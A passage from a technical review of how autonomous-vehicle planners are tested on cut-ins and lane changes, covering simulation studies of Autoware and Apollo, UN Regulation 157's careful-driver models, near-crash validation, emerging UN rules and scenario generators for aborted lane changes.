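JAIST also set the lateral speed and included quick lane changes, which Autoware often forecast too slowly. The Mcity tests defined each case by gap and relative speed alone, so the neighbour's lateral speed did not make some cases harder than others.

Finally, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true positions of all vehicles, whereas JAIST's Autoware had to detect the neighbour in simulated sensor data. Using true positions helps isolate the planner and predictor, but it can't show that the complete system is safe.

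The two teams may also have used different versions of Autoware. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the JAIST cut-ins on one version, with and without perception, and vary the lateral speed.

### When the ego vehicle changes lanes

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. In their lane-change test, the ego vehicle approaches a vehicle in its own lane and may move into the next lane, where one car is ahead and another is coming up from behind at up to 80 km/h.

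They look for the smallest distances at which the lane change is certain to be possible. For the car behind, the condition is:

distance behind ≥ v × (13.5 / u) + B(v)

The car behind travels at *v* and the ego vehicle at *u*. The first term is how far the car behind travels while the ego vehicle covers the 13.5 m it needs to reach the new lane. B(v) is the distance the car behind needs to stop. The car ahead must be at least B(u) away. These limits are strict because the car behind rarely has to stop completely, so a lane change into a smaller gap can still be safe.

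Li and colleagues concentrated their tests around the distances at which each autopilot switches from waiting to going.

| Autopilot | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Planning failures partway across | Some collisions, failures and stops between lanes | Changes lanes safely only with at least 190 m ahead and 180 m behind; otherwise waits, fails or stops between lanes | Much the same, with limits of 210 m ahead and 190 m behind |
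| Autoware | Never changes lanes | Never changes lanes | Never changes lanes | Never changes lanes |
| Carla | Collisions near the smallest gaps it accepts | Collisions near the smallest gaps it accepts | Never changes lanes | Never changes lanes |
| LGSVL | Collisions near the switch | Collisions near the switch | Collisions near the switch | Collisions near the switch |

Apollo's failures are especially relevant to lateral uncertainty. It started lane changes that it could not finish, and sometimes stopped between the lanes in the path of the car behind. LGSVL's collisions at 15 and 20 m/s happened because it slowed down while changing lanes and reached the gap too late. Li and colleagues conclude that keeping its speed would have prevented them.

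**Why Autoware never changed lanes.** Li and colleagues traced Autoware's caution about changing lanes to two rules. While the car is moving, Autoware plans lane changes at such a shallow angle that it would hit a vehicle 54.3 m ahead in its own lane. It needs only 49.8 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it can be at a safe following distance and still be too close to steer around the vehicle ahead.

If it stops first, it can use a steeper angle, but then the rule for the car behind gets in the way. The distance Autoware requires is:

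3v + v²/2 − u²/2

With *v* at 22.2 m/s and *u* at zero, this comes to 313 m, almost the longest distance in the test. In the formula, the car behind takes three seconds to react and then brakes at only 1 m/s². If it braked at 5 m/s², the required distance would be 116 m.

Li and colleagues record excessive caution as well as collisions, because an autopilot that never changes lanes will never collide while changing lanes. Autoware was not cautious everywhere. When it had to merge from a side road at 10 or 15 m/s, it sometimes slowed or stopped at the merging point, and the car coming up behind hit it.

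A planner can also appear too cautious because of how the test is set up. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) applies a similar test to Transfuser, an end-to-end system, at 4 m/s. Transfuser would not change lanes with a stationary vehicle less than 45 m ahead. But the test placed the vehicle 1.9 m ahead. At 4 m/s the ego vehicle would reach it in half a second, and moving 1.8 m sideways in that time would take a lateral acceleration of about 16 m/s², far beyond the grip of its tyres. Transfuser was right not to change lanes in that position, even though a 45 m limit is too strict at that speed.

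### How simulated neighbours bias the result

A scripted neighbouring vehicle cuts in regardless of what the ego vehicle does. For more realistic traffic, testers can replay recordings, simulate drivers who react to the ego vehicle, or train simulated ones to create difficult situations for it, though each method distorts the results differently.

**Replayed traffic** moves every other vehicle exactly as it moved in a recording. The timing and sideways paths are real, but they fit the movements of the car that the ego vehicle replaces. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than that car did, a replayed vehicle behind may drive into it because it can't react. If the ego vehicle is further forward, a replayed neighbour may move into its side, where a real driver would have waited. These false collisions penalise planners that drive differently from the recorded car, including those that drive better.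 Replay also hides one disadvantage of caution, since a replayed neighbour can't take advantage of a gap that the ego vehicle opens.

**Reactive drivers** avoid these false collisions but can make a risky planner look safe. Li and colleagues saw this when Apollo merged at 15 m/s. They calculated that the approaching car had to be at least 103 m away for a safe merge. But in many cases Apollo merged safely with the car only 65 to 85 m away, because the car stopped to let it in. When the car started 90 to 150 m away, it moved aside within its lane and passed first while Apollo waited. The successful merges depended on the other car yielding, and an inattentive driver might have caused a collision.

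**Adversarial drivers** are designed to expose the planner's weaknesses, so a raw count of collisions with them greatly overstates the danger on a real road. Liu and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. In the second part of the Mcity assessment, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated city route among vehicles trained to make dangerous manoeuvres more often than people do. The corrected rate was about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

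The correction is only as accurate as the underlying model of normal traffic. Without the adversarial behaviour, that model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The match supports the model's overall crash rate, which includes crashes at junctions and roundabouts, but it doesn't show that the model produces sudden cut-ins or hesitant drifts at the right rate.

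The laps exposed a weakness that the separate cut-in test had missed. When Autoware had the right of way, it did not respond to an aggressive driver from a side road or roundabout entry until that driver was in its path, which led to several crashes. In the cut-in test, it had been braking from the start.

In cut-in tests, a simulated neighbour should be able to start or abandon a lane change when the ego vehicle leaves a gap or speeds up. Many reactive simulations don't allow this. nuPlan, a planning benchmark introduced in 2021, has a reactive mode in which the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other cars' speed along their lanes. A neighbour can brake for the ego vehicle, but it can't respond to the ego vehicle slowing down by cutting in. The merging test by Bouzidi and colleagues used the same driver model. Neither test would penalise a planner for inviting more cut-ins by braking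 every time a neighbour drifts.

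## Deciding which cut-ins a vehicle must survive

No vehicle can avoid a collision in every cut-in, because the gap may be too short for its tyres to slow it in time. A rule against all collisions would force the planner to guard against everything a neighbouring vehicle could physically do, which in the running example meant braking at 5.6 m/s² beside every slower car. Regulators therefore have to decide which cut-ins a vehicle must survive and in which ones a collision is excusable.

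*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives the most detailed published answer to which cut-ins a vehicle must survive. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. National authorities apply it when they approve a type of vehicle. The figures below come from the version that took effect in January 2023.

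The regulation forbids "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose. Testers can apply this standard by putting a simulated driver through the same cut-in as the ego vehicle and checking whether the simulated driver crashes. But the simulated driver also needs a rule for when a drift becomes a cut-in, so its designers face the same problem as the designers of a predictor. The comparison sets only a minimum, since the regulation expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

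### The cut-in condition

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision with a neighbour that cuts in when three conditions hold:

1. The neighbour is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its speed.
2. Its lateral movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a reference point. That point is the moment when the outer edge of its nearer front tyre is 0.3 m beyond the lane marking.
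3. At the reference point, the time to collision is long enough:

time to collision > (closing speed) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Multiplying both sides of the third condition by the closing speed turns it into a minimum gap. The gap must exceed the distance needed to remove the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds of travel at the closing speed. The 0.35 seconds allows some time for the brakes to build up force.

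In the running example, the neighbour starts 30 m ahead, moves sideways at 1 m/s and is 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle. If its tyre is level with its side, it reaches the reference point after 1.15 seconds. The gap is then 18.5 m and the time to collision is 1.85 seconds. This is above the formula's limit of 1.18 seconds, so the ego vehicle must avoid the collision.

The second condition excludes very quick cut-ins. A neighbouring car that starts from the centre of a 3.5 m lane and moves sideways faster than 1.6 m/s reaches the reference point in less than 0.72 seconds. In JAIST's demonstration, Autoware crashed in a cut-in with a lateral speed of 1.6 m/s, which is almost exactly the limit for these lane and car widths. A slower cut-in can also be excluded if the car starts closer to the line. At 1 m/s, a car that starts 0.5 m closer moves visibly for only 0.65 seconds.

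The paragraph doesn't define how far a car must move before its movement counts as visible. In a smooth lane change, the first half-second or more looks like ordinary drift within the lane, so two testers could measure different times for the same cut-in.

The first condition excludes neighbours that brake as they enter, as the one in the Waymo example did. A separate paragraph requires the ego vehicle to avoid hitting a car in front that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in at less than the minimum following distance, which is 20.8 m at 50 km/h. Neither numerical rule therefore covers a neighbour that enters 7.6 m ahead, the median gap in the Waymo recordings, and then brakes.

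Even in these excluded cases, a vehicle must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and it must not switch off or change its control strategy unreasonably. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in, but doesn't quantify it.

### The first driver model

Annex 3 of the regulation contains two simulated drivers that authorities may use as guidance to sort cut-ins into preventable and unpreventable ones. The first is the careful driver from JAMA's framework, which JAIST used to judge Autoware. It can only brake, and it does so in a fixed sequence:

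1. It perceives a possible cut-in when the neighbour's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
5. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

In the running example, the neighbour passes the 0.375 m threshold after 0.375 seconds, so the model starts braking after about 1.5 seconds. The time to collision is then also about 1.5 seconds, which satisfies the fourth step. The gap is 14.8 m and shrinks by 9.5 m while the model slows to the neighbour's speed, leaving about 5 m.

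The two delays total 1.15 seconds however quickly the neighbour moves sideways, so a faster neighbour gets further into the ego lane before the model brakes. The table shows this for the same closing speed of 10 m/s. Its last two columns give the shortest gap at which the model avoids a collision and the shortest gap at which paragraph 5.2.5.2 requires avoidance, both measured at the start of the sideways movement.

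| Sideways speed | Neighbour's side when the model brakes | Shortest gap the model survives | Shortest gap the paragraph covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m over the line | 28.5 m | 34.8 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m over the line | 24.7 m | 23.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.25 m over the line | 23.5 m | 19.5 m |

The regulation's model of a careful driver avoids some collisions in slow drifts that the paragraph doesn't cover, but the paragraph is stricter for quick drifts. At 1.5 m/s and a starting gap of 21 m, the paragraph requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision that the model doesn't avoid. An authority that relied on the model alone would classify that collision as unpreventable.

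Ordinary wander takes a car past the 0.375 m threshold towards the ego lane about 6% of the time, assuming the standard deviation of 0.24 m used earlier. The model avoids most false alarms by reacting only when the time to collision is short, but it would still brake hard when overtaking a slower car that sits 0.4 m off-centre. Such braking doesn't matter when testers apply the model only to real cut-ins, but it would make the model a poor planner.

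### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The second simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, projects the neighbour's movement forward and brakes in proportion to the danger, with no wander threshold. "Fuzzy" means its measures of danger can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only "safe" or "unsafe".

The model first makes a *lateral check*. If the neighbour is ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle, the model compares two times:

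(side clearance) / (lateral speed) < (gap + both car lengths) / (closing speed) + 0.1 s

The left side is the time until the neighbour's side reaches the ego vehicle's path. The right side is roughly the time until the ego vehicle has completely passed the neighbour. If the neighbour would arrive first, the model moves to a *longitudinal check*, which has two measures.

The *proactive* measure asks whether the ego vehicle could stop if the neighbour braked hard. It resembles the longitudinal distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. With the ego vehicle at speed *u* and the neighbour at speed *w*, its two limits are:

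- safe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2 m
- unsafe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

The model subtracts 2 m from the gap and compares the result with these limits. The measure is 0 if the result is above the safe distance and 1 if it is below the unsafe distance, and it changes steadily in between.

The *critical* measure works in the same way but assumes that the neighbour holds its speed. For an ego vehicle that isn't already braking or accelerating, and with closing speed *v*, the limits are:

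- safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4)
- unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6)

If the critical measure is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the proactive measure. Otherwise it brakes at 4 to 6 m/s², depending on the critical measure. In both cases, braking starts after a 0.75-second delay.

In the running example, the side clearance is 1.7 m, so a neighbour moving sideways at 1 m/s would reach the ego vehicle's path in 1.7 seconds. This is less than the lateral check's threshold of 4.0 seconds for cars 4.5 m long, so the model detects a risk as soon as the sideways movement starts. The gap is far below the proactive measure's unsafe distance of 69 m but above the critical measure's safe distance of 20 m, so the model brakes at 4 m/s².

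| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts | after 1.5 s | after 0.75 s |
| Neighbour's side at that moment | 0.7 m over the line | 0.1 m short of the line |
| Deceleration | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Result with a starting gap of 30 m | about 5 m left | about 8 m left |
| Result with a starting gap of 24 m | collision at about 3 m/s | at least 2 m left |

With a starting gap of 24 m, the same cut-in is unpreventable according to one model and preventable according to the other. The regulation doesn't specify which model to use.

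The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes early partly because its lateral check becomes very sensitive when the closing speed is low. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and a neighbour 30 m ahead drives at 28 m/s and drifts towards the line at 0.1 m/s. The neighbour would take 17 seconds to reach the ego vehicle's path, but the ego vehicle would take more than 19 seconds to pass it, so the lateral check detects a risk. The proactive measure is 1 because the gap is shorter than the unsafe distance of 41.5 m. Taken literally, the formulas make the model brake at 4 m/s² for this drift, although Augustin and colleagues counted even 0.2 m/s as lane keeping. The first model would not react, because the time to collision is 15 seconds.

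### Both models in real near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the two models on cut-ins in which real drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The recordings come from SHRP2, a study that equipped the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers with cameras and radar. An earlier project had reviewed 209 near-crashes from SHRP2 and kept 51, leaving out traffic jams, distracted drivers and cases where the driver swerved instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues removed 13 more, mostly because of poor video, and reconstructed the remaining 38 from the front-camera footage.

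They then removed each driver's reaction from the recording. From the moment the driver had first slowed down, the simulated ego vehicle kept a constant speed until one of the models braked. The neighbour always followed its recorded path. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cut-ins ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
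| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Median position of the neighbour at that moment | 0.23 m short of the line | 0.24 m over the line | 0.30 m short of the line |
| Neighbour still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The first model responded to 34 of the 38 cut-ins, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human driver. It did not respond to the other four, none of which ended in a crash. In three of them, the time to collision was above 2 seconds when the model's delay ended and then kept rising, so the model never braked. In the fourth, the ego vehicle was already passing the neighbour.

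In all three crashes, the neighbouring vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast. Olleja and colleagues attribute the crashes to the position-only threshold and the fixed delay, neither of which accounts for urgency. The table of sideways speeds above shows the same weakness. A person who sees a car swerve can react before it is 0.375 m off-centre, and probably reacts faster than they would to a slow drift.

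The Fuzzy Safety Model braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 cut-ins, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be overly careful and that the first model is neither competent nor careful.

The comparison slightly favours the human drivers. Every recording was a near-crash, so the drivers were certain to have a perfect record. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also date a driver's reaction from the moment deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which lifting a foot off the accelerator can cause, whereas they date a model's reaction from when it starts braking. This difference may explain part of the first model's half-second delay.

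Other choices may have had the opposite effect, favoring the first model. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and SHRP2 found most near-crashes by searching for hard braking or swerving, so it would have missed drivers who noticed the cut-in early and slowed gently. A truly careful driver might have reacted sooner than this group did, which would make the first model look worse. The evidence that the model brakes too late for quick cut-ins is therefore fairly strong, but its crash rate is uncertain. It crashed in three of the 24 cut-ins that required a response, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 32%.

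Evidence against the Fuzzy Safety Model also comes from ordinary traffic. In 2022, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which publishes software for the model, applied both models to the highD recordings. According to Olleja and colleagues, the Fuzzy Safety Model often braked in that comparison for neighbours that never crossed the lane marking. Ordinary driving can reveal this fault but contains few emergencies in which to observe late braking. The near-crashes can't reveal it, because every one of them contains a real cut-in.

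If the simulated driver reacts too late, authorities will excuse collisions that real drivers avoid, and a vehicle could pass the comparison while being more dangerous than an attentive driver. Autoware's crashes in JAIST's tests are more serious than they first appear, because the simulated driver that avoided them was slow to react.

If the simulated driver reacts too early, the standard may require more than a careful human driver could achieve. Olleja and colleagues describe a vehicle in the next lane that wanders slightly, stays in its lane for a second or two and then cuts in sharply. The Fuzzy Safety Model would start braking at the first movement and might avoid the collision, while a careful person would ignore that movement and might crash. To match the model, an ego vehicle would need to brake when a neighbouring vehicle wanders slightly.

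Olleja and colleagues recommend checking such models on both crashes and near-crashes, and comparing when they brake as well as whether they crash. They also suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the neighbouring vehicle's lateral speed or the time until it enters the ego vehicle's path. Another candidate is Waymo's NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict") model. Its response starts when the other driver departs from expected behaviour, so a sudden swerve can trigger a faster response than a gradual drift.

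### Track and road tests

Annex 5 of Regulation 157 requires physical cut-in tests on a track. Simulation can support the approval but can't replace these tests. The neighbouring vehicle must be a car in some runs and, where a suitable test dummy exists, a motorcycle in others. The tests must also vary:

- the gap, closing speed and time to collision
- the neighbour's lateral speed and lateral acceleration
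- its movement along the lane, with runs in which it holds its speed, speeds up and slows down.

This list is broader than paragraph 5.2.5.2, which covers only neighbouring vehicles that hold their speed. But the annex leaves the values and the number of runs to the approval authority, which must include both difficult and unavoidable cut-ins. Its choice of values can change the result, because a vehicle that passes when another cuts in at a lateral speed of 0.8 m/s may fail at 1.5 m/s.

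The regulation offers a different scale of difficulty for each driver model:

| Level | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Braking below 5 m/s² is enough | Proactive measure of 0.85 or less |
| Intermediate | – | Proactive measure above 0.85, critical measure below 0.9 |
| Difficult | Needs at least 5 m/s² | Critical measure of 0.9 or more |
| Unavoidable | A collision even at 7.6 m/s² | The model collides |

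The vehicle doesn't have to prevent a collision that a cut-in makes unavoidable, but the manufacturer has to show that the system doesn't abandon or change its control strategy unreasonably. The manufacturer may show this with documents if the authority agrees.

The regulation covers unnecessary braking in much less detail. The track tests check that the vehicle doesn't brake hard for harmless objects on the road, such as a manhole lid, and that it keeps its lane with another vehicle close beside it. The minimum list doesn't include a neighbouring vehicle that drifts towards the line but stays in its lane. Assessors check for "phantom" braking during the road test, but the check need only be qualitative, so a vehicle can pass without anyone counting how often it brakes for such drifting.

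**When the ego vehicle cuts in.** The regulation also limits how much the ego vehicle's own lane changes may disturb the driver behind. If that driver is approaching faster, the ego vehicle must not make them brake harder than 3 m/s², and the distance between the cars must never fall below one second of the ego vehicle's travel. With the approaching car at speed *v* and the ego vehicle at speed *u*, the required distance when the ego vehicle's tyre crosses the marking is:

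0.4(v − u) + (v − u)²/(2 × 3) + u

The 0.4 seconds is the other driver's assumed delay after the crossing. It applies only if, for at least a second before the crossing, the ego vehicle was moving sideways and could detect the full width of the approaching car. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds.

For an ego vehicle at 50 km/h and an approaching car at 80 km/h, the formula gives about 29 m, while the rule that kept Autoware from changing lanes in the tests by Li and colleagues would require about 216 m. A planner that follows the regulation can therefore use far more gaps, but it relies on the other driver to notice the lane change and brake in time.

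The ego vehicle must also avoid colliding with another car that is changing lanes into the same space. The regulation requires the ego vehicle to consider the other car's indicator and movement, as well as the surrounding traffic. The track tests must include at least one such conflict.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global requirements for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 sets out these requirements for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does so under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

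Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date, but that depends on whether member countries object. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

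The new rules keep the careful driver as the standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that catalogues UN documents on vehicle rules, lists four main requirements for the global technical regulation:

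- a safety management system within the company
- validation in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a *safety case*, which is a documented argument that the system is safe, with the supporting evidence
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the other countries that China had based its national regulation on the draft but added further, more detailed provisions.

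In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, expressed concern about the careful-driver requirement and asked for requirements that can be assessed and verified. The concern is reasonable, because the two models in Regulation 157 already give different results for the same cut-in.

Officials have tried to settle the meaning of the requirement in a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a United Kingdom proposal from May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard. They could base the explanation on a simulated reference driver or on a description of how a careful driver behaves. A later proposal in the same document treats the careful driver as a general concept, presumes no single method to be better, and calls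 for care in selecting and interpreting data about human drivers. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent a version of the guidance to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

This flexibility lets manufacturers replace the two flawed models with better ones, but it also lets them choose a lenient one. An authority can guard against this by asking how the chosen driver model responds to quick cut-ins and to ordinary drifting within a lane, and by comparing those responses with recordings of human drivers.

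The rules will probably change again soon. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group responsible for them plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In October 2026 Japan asked the group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. If a system responded late to a cut-in, for example, they might not know whether the network failed to predict the lane change or predicted it but didn't brake in time.

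## Testing with aborted lane changes

Almost every cut-in test described so far ends with the neighbouring vehicle in the ego lane, so a planner can pass these tests by braking whenever a neighbouring vehicle drifts towards the lane. An aborted lane change begins the same way, but the vehicle returns to its original lane. To handle it well, the planner has to prepare for both outcomes, detect that the vehicle has turned back, and resume normal speed without endangering anyone else.

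### Four ways to fail

The planner may brake hard for a car that never enters its lane. In the running example, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the neighbour, 30 m ahead, drives at 20 m/s. Suppose the planner treats the cut-in as certain and brakes at 4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds before the neighbour turns back. The ego vehicle loses 6 m/s, and a driver behind who copies the braking 1.15 seconds later ends up 6.9 m closer to it.

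The ego vehicle may also release the brake too early. Suppose it follows the contingency plan and brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds, which leaves a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s. The neighbour then stops moving sideways for a second, close to the line, before continuing into the ego vehicle's lane. If the ego vehicle kept braking gently during that second, it must then brake at 5.4 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it released the brake, it must brake at 8.0 m/s², and if it sped up at 1 m/s², it must brake at 11.6 m/s². The last two rates exceed the 7.6 m/s² that JAMA assumes for an emergency stop. A Bayesian filter that distinguishes only lane changes from wander is prone to this error, because a pause lowers the probability of a lane change much as a retreat does.

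A planner that acts on the most likely prediction can alternate between two plans while the neighbouring car stays near the lane line. Over two seconds, braking at 2 m/s² in half-second bursts with half-second breaks slows the car by 2 m/s, the same as steady braking at 1 m/s². But the passengers feel two jolts, and the driver behind sees the brake lights flash twice.

The fourth failure is to steer into the space that the neighbour seems to be leaving. Suppose the neighbour is 20 m ahead with its centre on the lane line, and the closing speed is still 10 m/s. If the neighbour keeps moving over at 1 m/s while the ego vehicle moves the other way at 1 m/s, their paths are clear of each other after 1.8 seconds, when the ego vehicle is about 2 m behind. If the neighbour turns back, both cars move sideways in the same direction at the same speed, so after 1.8 seconds the ego vehicle is still directly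 behind the neighbour, about 2 m away and closing at 10 m/s.

### How often drivers turn back, and how far they get

Figures for how often motorway drivers abort lane changes are hard to find, and studies that seem to provide them often count something else. In nearly a third of the "interrupted" lane changes that *Investigating Lane Change Behaviors and Difficulties for Senior Drivers* examines in the SHRP2 recordings, the driver changed lanes without enough space and cut off a vehicle behind, so an interrupted lane change can end as a cut-in. *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles* counts a lane change as "failed" if the driver intended it but did not perform it. The researchers inferred the intention from eye and head movements, the indicator and the traffic, so the car may never have moved sideways.

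*When do drivers abort an overtaking maneuver on two-lane rural roads* reports a driving-simulator experiment in which 100 drivers aborted 116 of 670 overtaking manoeuvres, or 17%. The size of the gap in the oncoming traffic was one of the factors that affected the decision. Motorway drivers face no oncoming traffic, and people may start riskier manoeuvres in a simulator than on a road, so the 17% is weak evidence of how often drivers abort lane changes on motorways.

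The evidence about hesitation is better. In *Empirics and Models of Fragmented Lane Changes*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied 1,064 lane changes by cars on a Californian motorway, using paths from NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle movements taken from video. In 270 of the lane changes, about a quarter, the car paused partway across. These took 7.9 seconds on average, against 4.7 for the rest. The two periods of movement averaged 2.6 and 2.7 seconds, leaving about 2.6 seconds for the pause. During the pause, the middle of the car's front was on average 0.15 m from the lane marking, with a spread of about 0.7 m.

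All of these drivers completed the lane change, so a planner that treated the pause as an aborted lane change would have been wrong 270 times. The pauses also tended to occur when the following car in the new lane was close, and in a cut-in the ego vehicle is that following car. Human followers seem to have been unsure too. They were already making room ten seconds before the car crossed the marking when the lane change was continuous, but started only about six seconds before when it had a pause.

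These results come from 45 minutes of afternoon traffic at one site. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues counted any sideways movement slower than about 0.33 m/s as stationary, so some of the pauses may have been slow drifts. The results support including a pause of two or three seconds in a test, but not assuming any particular rate of aborted lane changes.

### How data cleaning removes aborted lane changes

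Recordings of ordinary traffic should contain many aborted lane changes, but researchers often remove them before analysing the data. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* dropped every lane change that came within five seconds of another by the same vehicle, and kept 1,231. This filter was meant to remove drivers who turned back, drivers who crossed two lanes quickly, and cars that the tracking software had briefly placed in the wrong lane, so counting the excluded cases would not give the number of aborts.

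The practice continues in work on predicting lane changes. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) excludes any path with both a left and a right lane change within the prediction period, because such paths blur the boundary between the classes. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) keeps only vehicles with exactly one lane change, and further filtering left 307 examples. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues also excluded drivers who made two or more lane changes in succession.

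These filters find an aborted lane change only if the recording shows the car in the new lane and then back in the old one. NGSIM assigns a car to a lane by the middle of its front bumper. With lanes 3.5 m wide, a car that moves 1.7 m sideways and returns has not changed lanes by this rule, so it stays in the data as a lane keeper. If it moves 1.8 m and returns within five seconds, it counts as two lane changes and the filter deletes both. In the running example, 1.7 m is also where the neighbour begins to overlap the ego vehicle's path. The filter therefore removes the aborts most likely to require braking, and the others are labelled as lane keeping.

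A better count would start from the sideways movement. Researchers could search the highD recordings, which locate cars to within 0.1 m, for cars whose side touched the line and then moved away. Ordinary wander has a standard deviation of 0.24 m, so it would take a car that far towards one side only about 0.02% of the time. Researchers could then check the video for tracking errors and record how far each car went, how long it stayed there and how quickly it returned.

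### Existing tests

A few published scenarios resemble an aborted lane change but can only identify a planner that hesitates, not show how a planner responds when a neighbouring vehicle hesitates. Foretellix, a company that makes test software for automated vehicles, lists several patterns of movement in *Change lane evaluation scenarios*. In "regret", the ego vehicle is at the lane boundary for at least one second and then returns to its original lane. In "hugger", it stays in the middle of the road for at least three seconds and may not finish the lane change. Both describe the ego vehicle's movement, and neither has settings for depth or speed.

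ASAM, a standards organisation, publishes *Double lane changer* as an example of how to write a scenario in its simulation format. The ego vehicle drives at 130 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, 70 m behind another car at the same speed. A third car overtakes at 170 km/h, moves into the gap once it is 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle, and immediately changes back to avoid the car in front. The third car completes the first lane change before it begins the second, so the scenario doesn't test how the planner handles a car that turns back partway. The third car is also faster than the ego vehicle, so the gap between them grows throughout.

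### CrashDojo

*CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) can make a simulated neighbouring car come partly over the lane line and go back. It starts from real traffic scenes and uses US crash statistics to choose which nearby car should cause trouble and how. That car may brake in front of the ego vehicle, cut in, cross its path, or intrude into its lane with or without returning. The car, manoeuvre and timing stay fixed for the whole run, but a learned traffic model recalculates the car's exact path every half-second in response to what the ego vehicle has done.

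For an intrusion with a return, the car's target lateral offset is:

d(t) = d₀ + A·S((t − t₀) / T_in) + (d_ret − d₀ − A)·S((t − t₀ − T_in − T_hold) / T_out)

The neighbouring car starts at offset d₀. At time t₀ it begins to move sideways, covering a distance A over T_in seconds. It holds that offset for T_hold seconds, then moves to offset d_ret over T_out seconds. S is the same fifth-degree curve as in the idealised lane change and rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the running example, an A of 1.15 m puts the neighbour's side 0.3 m over the line. Where the map includes the lane boundary, the system measures the intrusion from that boundary and checks the outline of the whole car.

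The simulated car also tries to hit the ego vehicle. Its path minimises a cost that rewards early contact and penalises departing from the requested manoeuvre, driving off the road or hitting other traffic. A real driver who turns back is usually trying to avoid a collision, so the simulated car may behave quite differently during its return.

Jing and colleagues tested five planners, two learned and three rule-based, on 200 scenes. Half the scenes came from nuPlan and half from nuScenes, another public dataset. The team compared its system with SAFE-SIM, an earlier generator of dangerous traffic.

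| Scenes and planners | Ego vehicle touches the chosen car: CrashDojo / SAFE-SIM | Chosen car touches other traffic: CrashDojo / SAFE-SIM |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned | 34.5% / 34.5% | 10.5% / 20.0% |
| nuPlan, rules | 9.7% / 9.7% | 18.7% / 26.0% |
| nuScenes, learned | 20.5% / 11.5% | 12.0% / 16.0% |
| nuScenes, rules | 7.3% / 8.0% | 14.0% / 14.7% |

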